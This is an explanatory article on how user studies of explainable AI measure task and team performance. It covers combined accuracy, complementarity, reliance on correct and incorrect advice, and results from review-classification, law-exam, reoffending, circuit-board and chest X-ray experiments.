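# Task and team performance as outcome measures in user studies of explainable AI

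## What is measured when people work with an AI that explains itself

Explainable AI is the field of research that develops ways to show people why an AI system gave a particular output or took a particular action. An *explanation* is the information the user gets, such as highlighted words in a product review, a heat map on an X-ray, or a spoken reason when a self-driving car brakes. Developers have many techniques for producing explanations. Researchers test whether these explanations help people by running user studies, experiments in which participants work with an AI system under controlled conditions.

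*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 papers, about 0.7% of the literature under review, had tested their claims on human participants. Many of the 128 only asked people whether they found a method explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously defective rival. These answers record opinions. In a study of task performance, which is a harder test, participants do a job with the AI, and researchers check whether they do it better, faster or more safely with the explanation.

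### Four conditions and what their differences mean

In a typical experiment, the participant sees a case, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray. The AI gives its answer, with or without an explanation, and the participant makes the final decision. The researchers choose cases whose correct answers they know (the "ground truth") and score each decision against them. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and it is called *combined accuracy*, or team accuracy, when a person decides with an AI's advice. For tasks with no known answer, researchers have measured how much people's labels agree with one another, according to the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021). Agreement is a weaker measure because people can agree on a wrong answer.

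A study can obtain four accuracies on the same cases:

- the person alone, with no AI;
- the AI alone, which takes no participants at all, only a run of the system over the cases;
- the person with an unexplained AI, who sees the AI's answer and nothing about its reasons;
- the person with an explained AI, who sees the answer and the explanation.

In a hypothetical experiment with 100 cases, a person gets 70% right alone, 76% with an AI that gives no explanations, and 79% with an AI that explains itself. The AI alone gets 80%.

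| Comparison | Question | Difference in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | Does the explanation add anything to the AI's bare answer? | +3 points |
| Unexplained AI against person alone | Does the bare answer help the person? | +6 points |
| Explained AI against person alone | Do the answer and the explanation together help the person? | +9 points |
| Explained AI against AI alone | Does the pair beat the machine by itself? | −1 point |

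In this dataset, people who worked with an explainable AI were 9 points more accurate than people who worked without AI, but less accurate than the AI working alone. The 9-point gain can be mistaken for the effect of explanations, but 6 of those points come from seeing the AI's answer. Only the remaining 3 points isolate the *explanation effect*, which is performance with the AI and its explanation minus performance with the AI's answer alone.

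Two of the other comparisons have names. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates *human augmentation*, where a person with an AI performs better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where the combination performs better than either the person or the AI alone. Synergy is also called *complementary performance*. The invented pair achieves augmentation but not synergy.

The test for complementarity has a formal version. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes it as a yes-or-no property, with "loss" standing for any measure of error:

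$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}},\, L_{\text{AI}})$$

With error rates as the loss, the team in the example has 21% against a minimum of 20%, so it fails the test. A team with 45% errors would also fail, and the result doesn't show how close a team came or whether the explanation narrowed the gap. The test also doesn't assume that the person only picks between two existing answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that in a task with several possible answers, the pair may settle on one that neither the human nor the AI proposed at the start.

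Which comparison matters depends on the decision being made. A hospital that already has the AI but must leave the diagnosis to a doctor should care about the increase from 76% to 79%. A firm that can automate the whole job should note that the AI scored 80% on its own.

### Who sees which condition

The differences in the table are only as reliable as the assignment of participants to conditions. In a *between-subjects* design, each participant works in one condition, and researchers compare the groups. In a *within-subjects* design, each participant works in every condition, and researchers compare each person's results across conditions. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that slightly more than 55% used between-subjects designs, around 30% used within-subjects designs, and about 15% mixed the two.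 One mixed study compared groups with and without explanations, and showed each participant in the explanation group more than one type of explanation.

Between-subjects studies need more people, because the groups may differ in skill by chance. They usually have at least around 30 participants, and one in the review had 1,250 across five conditions. Within-subjects studies need fewer, which suits research on scarce experts. One study in the review had fourteen medical professionals, and another had five radiologists. But someone who sees the AI without explanations first and with them second may do better the second time through practice alone, so researchers have to vary the order of the conditions or otherwise guard against this effect.

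Researchers can also measure a person's unaided performance within each trial by asking for an answer before showing the AI's output, then allowing a revision. This is efficient, but *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* notes that it makes people engage more deliberately with their own decision instead of relying on the model. The effect of explanations in such a study may therefore not carry over to a workplace where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

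Many experiments compare several kinds of explanation with each other but have no condition where the AI gives no explanation. Rong and colleagues object that one kind will always perform best, while the overall benefit of explanations stays unknown. They recommend a baseline without explanations, and suggest random explanations as a further control for studies that compare techniques. If people do as well with random highlights as with real ones, the content of the explanation cannot be what helped them.

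### Why measure performance at all

The usual rationale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which hypothesizes that good explanations satisfy users and help them build a sound *mental model*, an understanding of how the AI works and where it fails. This mental model should in turn lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Each of these outcomes needs its own measurement, because an explanation can achieve one without achieving the next.

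In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) single out a 2012 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues as one of the cleanest comparisons of explanation with no explanation. Participants corrected a music recommender by giving it feedback on things like a song's tempo or popularity. Those who received richer explanations at the outset quickly built sound mental models, which the others failed to do over five days. Yet on Mueller and colleagues' reading, the richer explanations did not make people better at correcting the system overall. The participants whose mental models improved most did correct it more efficiently, so understanding was still linked to performance for some people.

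Hoffman and colleagues distinguish three levels of performance. At the task level, researchers count successes within a set time, or the trials people need to reach a set standard. At the user level, they look at how well the person predicts what the AI will do in typical and unusual cases. The "work system" level covers the person, the machine and the job together. Efficiency alone is not enough at this level, because a system that raises output may also make for an unhappy workplace.

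They add that the evaluation of an explainable AI "cannot be neatly divorced" from the evaluation of the user or of the human-machine system as a whole. In the invented experiment, the person would have got 70 decisions right alone and the AI 80, and most of those cases presumably overlap, so it is hard to say how many of the 79 correct decisions to credit to the person. A better AI would probably raise the score credited to the user even if the user had learned nothing.

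To get explanations, developers sometimes replace an opaque model with a simpler one whose workings people can read. This changes the advice as well as the explanation, so either could cause a difference in combined accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore count the AI's own capability as part of performance, so that researchers would notice if the explainable system was weaker. Hoffman and colleagues suggest two baselines: productivity in current practice, and the same system with its explanations "somehow hobbled". The hobbled system is the better control for measuring the effect of the explanation, since the AI's answers stay the same.

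They also say that perhaps the most powerful and direct test of a work system is how easily prospective users adopt it. This is hard to accept as a measure of performance, because people can adopt a tool that leaves their decisions no better than before. They concede in the same passage that many users may be content with shallow explanations, and may even prefer a system that gives them.

### What researchers have counted as performance

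About twenty of the 97 papers in the review by Rong and colleagues measure how well people perform together with an AI. The most common measure is the percentage of correct decisions, but one study used the time to complete the task, and one on chess used both the percentage of games won and a percentile rank for the player's moves. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) adds the number of errors, which was measured in a study where people identified activities in cooking videos.

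*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* divides performance measures into efficacy (the quality of decisions) and efficiency (their speed). Accuracy, a measure of efficacy, treats all mistakes alike, so when a missed case is worse than a false alarm, researchers report the two error rates separately. When participants give probabilities instead of definite answers, researchers can use the Brier score, which the survey defines as one minus the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.96 if it happens and 0.36 if it does not. Efficiency is usually measured as the time people spend on the task, or the number of items they finish when the time is fixed.

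These figures mean little without a point of comparison. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of two surgeons. A carpal tunnel specialist who succeeds less than 90% of the time may be in trouble, while a spinal surgeon with a 90% success rate would be considered a miracle worker. Time is even harder to interpret, because explanations take time to study. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a fair evaluation has to weigh this extra time against the consequences of the errors it prevents. They imagine a drone that is more likely to complete its mission with explanations but works more slowly, so it would score worse in a study that reported only speed.

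The surveys differ on what counts as performance. Hoffman and colleagues count correctly predicting the AI's next output as user performance, while the other surveys, including Ma's, treat it as a measure of understanding. Rong and colleagues classify the number of bugs that people find in a model under usability. The sentence "explanations improved performance" can therefore refer to quite different achievements in different papers, and a reader has to check what the participants were doing. Ma complains that the field has no standard evaluation system and that many researchers design their own.

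### Satisfaction, trust and reliance

User studies also measure things other than performance, under any of these definitions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists three things they typically measure: task performance, the ability to tell when to trust the model, and self-reported understanding and trust. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. Participants may also rate their own accuracy. These self-reports are judgements about the work or the system, and they can differ from how well people do the task.

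Trust is an attitude, whereas *reliance* is the behaviour of following the AI's advice. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* warns against treating one as a measure of the other, because workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice. Reliance is appropriate when people avoid both *over-reliance*, which is following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting its advice when it is right.

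Combined accuracy depends directly on reliance, so good accuracy is not necessarily a sign of good judgement. In the invented experiment, a participant who accepted every one of the AI's answers without looking at the cases would repeat all twenty of its mistakes and still score 80%, one point more than the people who had the explanations.

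## Combined accuracy in review classification and law-exam questions

If copying the AI is the best available strategy, a rise in combined accuracy may only mean that people copied it more. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made this criticism of earlier research on explanations. They collected eight results in which people with an explained AI had done better than people alone. In every case, the AI would have done better still with nobody checking it. Four of the eight show the pattern:

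| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

People working alone on the hotel reviews did barely better than chance. Anything that made them accept more of the AI's answers would have raised their score, including an explanation that taught them nothing about deception. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored more than 12 points higher than the average participant.

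Bansal and colleagues found one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations, but its researchers hadn't compared explanations with a simple alternative such as showing the system's rating.

### Matching the AI's accuracy to people's

Bansal and colleagues wanted to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, so they needed tasks on which people could do better than by copying the AI. They measured how accurate people were without help, then picked cases on which the AI was about equally accurate. When an AI is far more accurate than people, people may fail on nearly every case that the AI gets wrong, so they can correct almost none of its mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that people who are much less accurate than the AI can still help if their errors are independent of the AI's, but this is harder to observe. They reasoned that if explanations didn't help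 when people and the AI were about equally accurate, complementary performance (beating both the person alone and the AI alone) would be even less likely when their accuracy was unequal.

The study used three datasets: beer reviews, Amazon book reviews, and questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a reasoning exam that requires no legal knowledge. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained further for each task.

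| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's task | Positive or negative? | Positive or negative? | Choose one of four answers |
| Cases per participant | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People alone, in pilot studies | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone, on the chosen cases | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Cases the AI got wrong | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Some participants worked without an AI. Others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, such as 62.7%, but no explanation. This baseline is harder for explanations to beat than the answer alone, because a low score already signals that the answer may be wrong. On each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident.

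The remaining participants saw the answer, the confidence score and an explanation. A *one-sided* explanation supported only the AI's answer. For reviews, it highlighted the words that counted most towards that answer, as estimated by LIME, a standard technique for explaining single predictions. A *two-sided* explanation also supported the AI's second choice. If the AI called a review positive, for example, participants also saw the most negative words highlighted in another colour. An *adaptive* explanation was one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it wasn't.

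For reviews, the researchers also tested adaptive explanations that highlighted phrases one of them had chosen by hand, to see whether better explanations would help more. They found no automatic method that explained the law-exam answers well, so they wrote short arguments themselves, based on the preparation book.

The experiments had 1,626 participants, around 100 in each condition, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person worked in one condition and learned after every answer whether it was correct. Participants classifying reviews earned five cents per correct decision, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or one dollar for accuracy above 95%. The AI was 84% accurate, so a participant who always copied it would earn neither bonus.

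### Accuracy with and without explanations

On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw one-sided explanations got 88%. Both assisted groups achieved complementary performance, but the explanations did not improve accuracy.

Results were the same on the other datasets. Showing the AI's answer and confidence raised accuracy over unassisted participants by 2.2% in relative terms on book reviews and by 20.1% on law-exam questions. On all three datasets, every condition with an AI was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. No explanation condition was significantly more accurate than confidence alone, and one-sided and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly. The hand-picked highlights did no better than the automatic ones.

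A non-significant difference can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The beer experiment gives a fairly precise estimate because individual accuracies varied little (standard deviations of 5 and 6 points). With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 points. One-sided explanations could have done some harm, but a benefit of much more than half a point would be hard to reconcile with the data.

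Participants rated the explanations more favorably than their scores justified. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked highlights rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The gaps were similar on the other two datasets.

Bansal and colleagues separated the cases by whether the AI was right, and found that one-sided explanations made people more accurate when its advice was correct. On beer reviews and law-exam questions, the same explanations made people less accurate when the advice was wrong. People had become more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

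Book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong about them, one-sided explanations improved accuracy by 5% over confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to most people, who then learned to distrust it. Participants' accounts fit this: 30% of those judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law-exam questions. But the researchers also describe the AI's errors on books as unusually correlated with people's errors, which is hard to reconcile with mistakes that most people could see. The exception is also based on eight reviews, so a 5% improvement is less than half a review per participant.

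### How gains and losses cancel

The cancellation follows from how combined accuracy is calculated. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases on which its advice is correct. Let $r_1$ be the share of the person's final answers that are correct when the advice is correct, and $r_0$ the share that are correct when it is wrong.

Out of $n$ cases, the AI is right on $an$, and the person ends up right on $r_1$ of these, which makes $a n r_1$ correct decisions. The AI is wrong on the other $(1-a)n$ cases, which yield $(1-a) n r_0$ correct decisions. Adding the two and dividing by $n$ gives

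$$\text{combined accuracy} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Someone who copies every answer has $r_1 = 1$ and $r_0 = 0$, so their combined accuracy is $a$, the same as the AI's. Someone who always recognises bad advice and knows what to answer instead has $r_1 = r_0 = 1$. In a two-choice task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. On a law-exam question with four options, a person can rightly reject the AI's answer and still pick another wrong one, so $r_0$ depends on choosing the right alternative as well as spotting the mistake.

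Suppose an explanation makes people more trusting. It raises $r_1$ from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers $r_0$ from 0.50 to 0.30. With an AI that is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, people gain 40 correct decisions where the advice is good (from 720 to 760) and lose 40 where it is bad (from 100 to 60). The total is 820 both times. With a different AI, the same change in behaviour gives a different result:

| AI's accuracy | Combined accuracy without the explanation | With the explanation | Apparent result |
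|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.69 | Harm |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.82 | No effect |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.885 | Benefit |

Three research teams could run this experiment with three AIs and publish three contradictory conclusions about the explanation, though their participants had responded to it in exactly the same way. In general, writing $\Delta$ for the change that the explanation causes, it raises combined accuracy when

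$$a\,\Delta r_1 + (1-a)\,\Delta r_0 > 0$$

In the example, people lose four times as much on bad advice as they gain on good advice (0.20 against 0.05). The explanation therefore raises combined accuracy only if good advice is more than four times as common as bad advice, that is, if the AI's accuracy is above 0.8.

The explanation appears to help in the last row, but this is also the only case where the pair is less accurate than the AI alone (0.885 against 0.90). In the first row, the explanation lowers accuracy, but people improve on the AI with or without it. This supports the criticism of the earlier studies. When the AI is much better than its users, blind acceptance of its answers looks like a benefit of the explanation, and the user's involvement is hardest to justify on accuracy alone.

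The AI got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right ($a$ = 0.84), so good advice was 5.25 times as common as bad. A one-point gain in people's accuracy on those 42 reviews would offset a loss of more than five points on the other eight. At that level of AI accuracy, explanations could have almost no effect on overall accuracy and still make people considerably worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

The example assumes that $r_1$ and $r_0$ stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. In practice, people notice how good an AI is, especially when they get feedback after every answer, and adjust how much they trust it. A different AI also makes different mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot. So the formula can't predict the result of replacing one AI with another unless someone measures $r_1$ and $r_0$ again.

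### Income and reoffending predictions

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020, published at the AAAI conference in 2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues ran a similar comparison without matching the AI to people. They asked 300 Mechanical Turk participants to make two-choice predictions from descriptions of real people. Half predicted whether a person in US census data had a high or low income. The other half predicted whether a defendant in data from COMPAS, a system that gives defendants risk scores, had reoffended within two years.

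Within each half, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was an *anchor*, a short if-then rule listing facts about the person that determined the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were. Each participant made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

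In the income task, both people who saw only the AI's prediction and people who also saw its explanation were significantly more accurate than people without an AI. The two AI groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). In the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly. People without an AI got 63.7% right, not far below the AI itself, so its predictions could improve their accuracy less.

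Without the unexplained-AI condition, the researchers would have seen only a highly significant improvement over people working alone on the income task (p < 0.001). They note that crediting explainable AI for the improvement would have been a "reasonable but flawed inference".

They also write that a lack of statistical power does not explain why they found no effect of explanations. This claim is too strong, because they planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect and a useful explanation might have a small one. If the other groups varied as much as the people who judged reoffending alone (a standard deviation of 9.24 points), the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 50 is about 3.6 points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a true gain of two or three points.

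In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the cases apart. Explanations did not significantly change this ability, nor did they make people follow the AI more overall. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations produced two opposite changes that cancelled out, whereas Alufaisan and colleagues detected neither kind of change. The two results look the same if only combined accuracy is considered.

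Earlier experiments had produced mixed results on whether adding explanations improves accuracy over showing the AI's prediction alone. In the published version, Alufaisan and colleagues list two that found a benefit, on deceptive hotel reviews and on the fat content of food in pictures, and three that found no benefit or a loss, on loans and reoffending, house prices and income. They suggest that explanations may help only with highly intuitive material. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that explanations led people to accept the AI's answers more often. Both positive results come from studies on Bansal and colleagues' list, where the AI was more accurate than people by 36 points on hotel reviews and 29 on nutrition. With gaps that large, greater acceptance would have been enough to raise accuracy. Five studies with different designs can't settle which account is right, but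 only the one based on acceptance also predicts that people get worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Researchers could check this by splitting the existing data by whether the AI was right.

One experiment used a 2019 language model, and the other used a small neural network and an even simpler classifier. The explanations were highlighted words or short rules. The figures don't carry over to explanations written by newer language models, which experiments on fact-checking have tested. But the same arithmetic still applies, so as AI systems become more accurate and give bad advice less often, an explanation that only makes people more compliant is more likely to show up as an improvement.

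### Accepting more advice or choosing better

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out how acceptance and accuracy constrain each other in two-choice tasks. A final decision is correct if the person accepts correct advice or overrides wrong advice. In the formula, $a\,r_1$ and $(1-a)\,r_0$ are the shares of all decisions that fall into these two cases. The paper distinguishes the *quantity* of reliance, which is how much of the advice people accept, from its *quality*, which is how well they choose what to accept.

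How often people follow an AI's advice is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They get every answer right if they override only the AI's wrong answers, but just a third right if they override only its correct ones.

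Accuracy alone is just as poor a measure of reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI with 70% accuracy and people who accept half of its advice at random, which gives a combined accuracy of 50%. With one explanation, people become more sceptical and accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With another, they become more trusting and accept 90%, including every wrong answer. Combined accuracy is 60% in both cases. In the formula, the sceptical group has $r_1 = 0.43$ and $r_0 = 1$, and the trusting group has $r_1 = 0.86$ and $r_0 = 0$. If a study reported only accuracy, the two explanations would look equally good, even though people catch all of the AI's mistakes with the first and none with the second.

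Something like this happened in an experiment that Schoeffer and others published in 2024. The AI was right 57.1% of the time. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted gendered features, others saw explanations that highlighted features relevant to the task, and a third group saw none. Dividing the shares that Schoeffer and colleagues report by how often the AI was right or wrong gives $r_1$ and $r_0$:

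| Explanation | Advice accepted | Correct when the AI was right ($r_1$) | Correct when the AI was wrong ($r_0$) | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 67% | 50% | 59.5% |
| Task-relevant features | 61.0% | 66% | 45% | 56.9% |
| Gendered features | 56.5% | 63% | 52% | 58.0% |

Accuracy was slightly lower with both explanations. People accepted more of the AI's mistakes when the explanation highlighted task-relevant features. When it highlighted gendered features, they caught slightly more mistakes but rejected more correct advice. To fix these explanations, a designer would have to get people to override the AI more often in the first case and less often in the second.

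A reader can often recover this split from a paper that doesn't report it. For a two-choice task, three published figures are enough: the AI's accuracy $a$, the share of advice accepted $A$, and the combined accuracy $F$. The share of all decisions in which people accepted correct advice is then

$$a\,r_1 = \frac{F + A + a - 1}{2}$$

and subtracting this from $F$ leaves $(1-a)\,r_0$. Schoeffer and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people accepted 85.9% of the advice from an AI that was right about 67% of the time. It turns out that participants rejected about 15% of the correct advice and 13% of the wrong advice. Their overrides were no better than random.

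People can also outperform an AI by luck. Suppose a person who can't tell good advice from bad accepts seven of ten recommendations, and seven of the ten are correct. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate an 18.3% chance that this person will still beat the AI. Luck affects individual scores much more than averages over a hundred people, like those of Bansal and colleagues. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, 14 of the 200 people with an AI scored higher than it did, and 13 of them were predicting reoffending, where the AI was weaker. Ten of these 13 had no explanation and three had one. Luck may account for several of the 13, since a weak AI is easier to beat by chance than a strong one, so these counts are not good evidence that explanations stopped people from outperforming the AI.

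### Reporting results for correct and incorrect advice

For each condition, a study of combined accuracy should report the AI's accuracy, people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and the number of cases behind each figure. Adding participants does not fix a shortage of cases. If a thousand more people judged the same eight misclassified beer reviews, the study would have a very precise estimate of how people handle those eight reviews, but not of how they handle the AI's errors in general.

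A single acceptance rate doesn't show when people were correct and when they weren't, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out. Researchers also disagree on when acceptance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria, among them an acceptance rate above the AI's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for wrong advice than for correct advice. These two criteria can conflict. In the worked example with an AI accuracy of 0.8, and assuming two-choice decisions, the explanation raises acceptance from 82% to 90%. Both rates exceed 80%, so by the first criterion people rely on the AI too much with or without the explanation. But in both cases they accept correct advice more often than wrong advice (95% against 70% with the explanation), so their reliance isn't excessive by the second criterion.

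Agreement with the AI also doesn't prove that the AI influenced anyone. A person who agrees that a review is positive might have said so without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's initial answer matches the advice. When the two differ and one is correct, there are four possible outcomes: the person rightly or wrongly keeps their answer, or rightly or wrongly switches. Researchers can count these only if they ask for an answer before showing the advice. Bansal and colleagues showed the advice from the start, so they could not tell which individual decisions the AI had changed. They could still attribute the average difference between conditions to the explanations because they had assigned participants at random.

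More recent work again compares a prediction alone with a prediction and an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) says it is still unclear whether explanations improve decisions beyond the prediction or mainly affect people's confidence. Its first study reveals information in stages within a single decision process to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. The paper concludes that the effectiveness of AI support depends on the task, and it recommends measuring how well people recover from the AI's errors as well as their overall performance.

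## Detection rates in factory inspection and chest X-ray reading

Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations when people and the AI were about equally accurate. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit with a stronger AI and expert participants. Factory workers looked for defective circuit boards, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. The explanations were heat maps, coloured overlays that mark the suspicious parts of an image. Most of the boards and X-rays were normal, so plain accuracy is a poor measure of how well people did.

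### Measuring performance when defects are rare

Suppose 20 of 200 boards are defective. An inspector who passes every board without looking judges 180 correctly, an accuracy of 90%. A second inspector finds 15 of the defective boards but also rejects 18 good ones, making 177 correct decisions, an accuracy of 88.5%. Accuracy alone therefore ranks the inspector who found no defects above the one who found most of them.

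Senoner and colleagues used three other measures:

- The *defect detection rate* is the share of defective items that the person rejects. For X-rays, it is the share of images with a lesion in which the radiologist reports one.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and the share of faultless items that the person approves.
- *Precision* is the share of rejected items that really are defective.

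As a formula,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{defective items rejected}}{\text{all defective items}} + \frac{\text{faultless items approved}}{\text{all faultless items}}\right)$$

| | Passes everything | Finds 15 defects, rejects 18 good boards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88.5% |
| Defect detection rate | 0% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82.5% |
| Precision | Undefined (nothing rejected) | 45% |

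Each measure has a weakness. An inspector who rejects every board has a perfect detection rate. Balanced accuracy doesn't reward this, but it fixes the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake. With nine good boards for every defective one, a missed defect counts as much as nine false alarms. A factory where a missed defect costs 50 times as much as a false alarm would need a different weighting. Precision depends on how common defects are, so a figure from an experiment with many defects doesn't apply to a workplace with few.

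### The factory and X-ray experiments

In both experiments, participants saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect or lesion and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. They randomly assigned participants to see either the score alone or the same score with a heat map, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the heat maps.

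| | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland | 113 radiologists in the United States |
| Score only / score and heat map | 22 / 26 | 61 / 52 |
| Images per participant | 200 | 50 |
| Images with a defect or lesion | 28 | 7 |
| AI's false alarms | 3 | 3 |
| Defects or lesions the AI missed | 2 | 2 |

The factory AI compared each board with pictures of faultless ones. Its heat map showed deviations in yellow to red and everything else in blue. Workers in both groups could also consult a reference picture of a faultless board, as they do in their normal work. The X-ray AI was a neural network, and its heat maps came from Grad-CAM, a standard technique for marking the regions that most influenced a network's prediction. Radiologists had an enlarged view of each X-ray but no reference picture.

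| | Boards, score only | Boards, with heat map | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | 10.71 s | 10.29 s |

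The researchers preregistered their hypotheses. They compared the groups with one-sided Welch's t-tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and estimated the size of each effect with a regression. For factory workers, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0, P = 0.001) and the detection rate by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4, P = 0.004). For radiologists, balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3, P = 0.010), but the detection rate did not change.

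The radiologists therefore improved only by raising fewer false alarms. Based on the averages, a radiologist with only the score reported lesions in about 20 of the 50 X-rays, six of them correctly. With heat maps, a radiologist reported lesions in about 16, again six correctly. Senoner and colleagues found that precision rose by 6.4 points (P = 0.014).

One in seven X-rays in the experiment showed a lesion, whereas Senoner and colleagues cite a rate in practice of roughly one chest X-ray in 500 with a lung nodule. If radiologists kept the same error rates on 10,000 ordinary X-rays, they would find about 18 of the 20 lesions with or without heat maps. Heat maps would reduce false alarms from about 3,200 to 2,300. Precision would still be below 1% in both groups, even though balanced accuracy would be the same as in the experiment. These numbers are only an illustration, because radiologists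 who see few lesions would probably become less ready to report them.

Heat maps did not significantly change how long people took. In the factory, though, decisions took about five seconds, and the margin of error on the difference was nearly one second. The averages also leave out six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had no heat maps, so heat maps may have saved more time than the averages show. Heat maps still raised balanced accuracy by 8.1 points when the researchers put every excluded worker back in, so the exclusions did not create the accuracy result.

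### Did people and the AI outperform the AI alone?

In the factory, workers with heat maps had a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, against 95.6% for the AI alone, and 19 of the 26 workers (73.1%) beat the AI individually. This looks like complementary performance, but the margin is small and Senoner and colleagues report no test of it. They also had no group of factory workers without an AI, so they didn't measure whether workers with heat maps did better than workers alone, which complementary performance also requires. Workers who saw the AI's score without heat maps reached only 88.6%, however, and it would be surprising if workers with no AI had done better than 95.6%.

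Most of the improvement came from workers rejecting correct advice less often. The AI was right about 195 boards. Workers who saw only the score overruled it on about 13 of these, while those with heat maps did so on about three. On the five boards that the AI got wrong, heat maps added only about half a correct decision per worker. A worker who copied the AI every time would have scored 95.6%, 7.0 points above the group without heat maps, so copying alone would have produced most of the 7.7-point gain.

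Heat maps helped the factory workers tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. The workers copied the AI more, but they also became better at overruling it when it was wrong (96.9% with heat maps against 86.4% without them, P = 0.007), although the evidence for this comes from only five boards. The one-sided explanations of Bansal and colleagues mostly made people accept more bad advice along with the good.

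The radiologists' result is closer to the older pattern. With heat maps, they accepted more of the AI's correct advice and slightly more of its wrong advice. The increase in wrong advice accepted was about a third of an X-ray per radiologist, too small to show that heat maps made them worse at catching mistakes. Senoner and colleagues explain their results by saying that experts followed good advice more and overruled bad advice more, but the radiologists did not overrule more bad advice, so this explanation fits only the factory results.

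Whether the radiologists outperformed the AI depends on the measure:

| | Radiologists with heat maps | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Detection rate | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Plain accuracy (calculated from the averages) | 79% | 90% |

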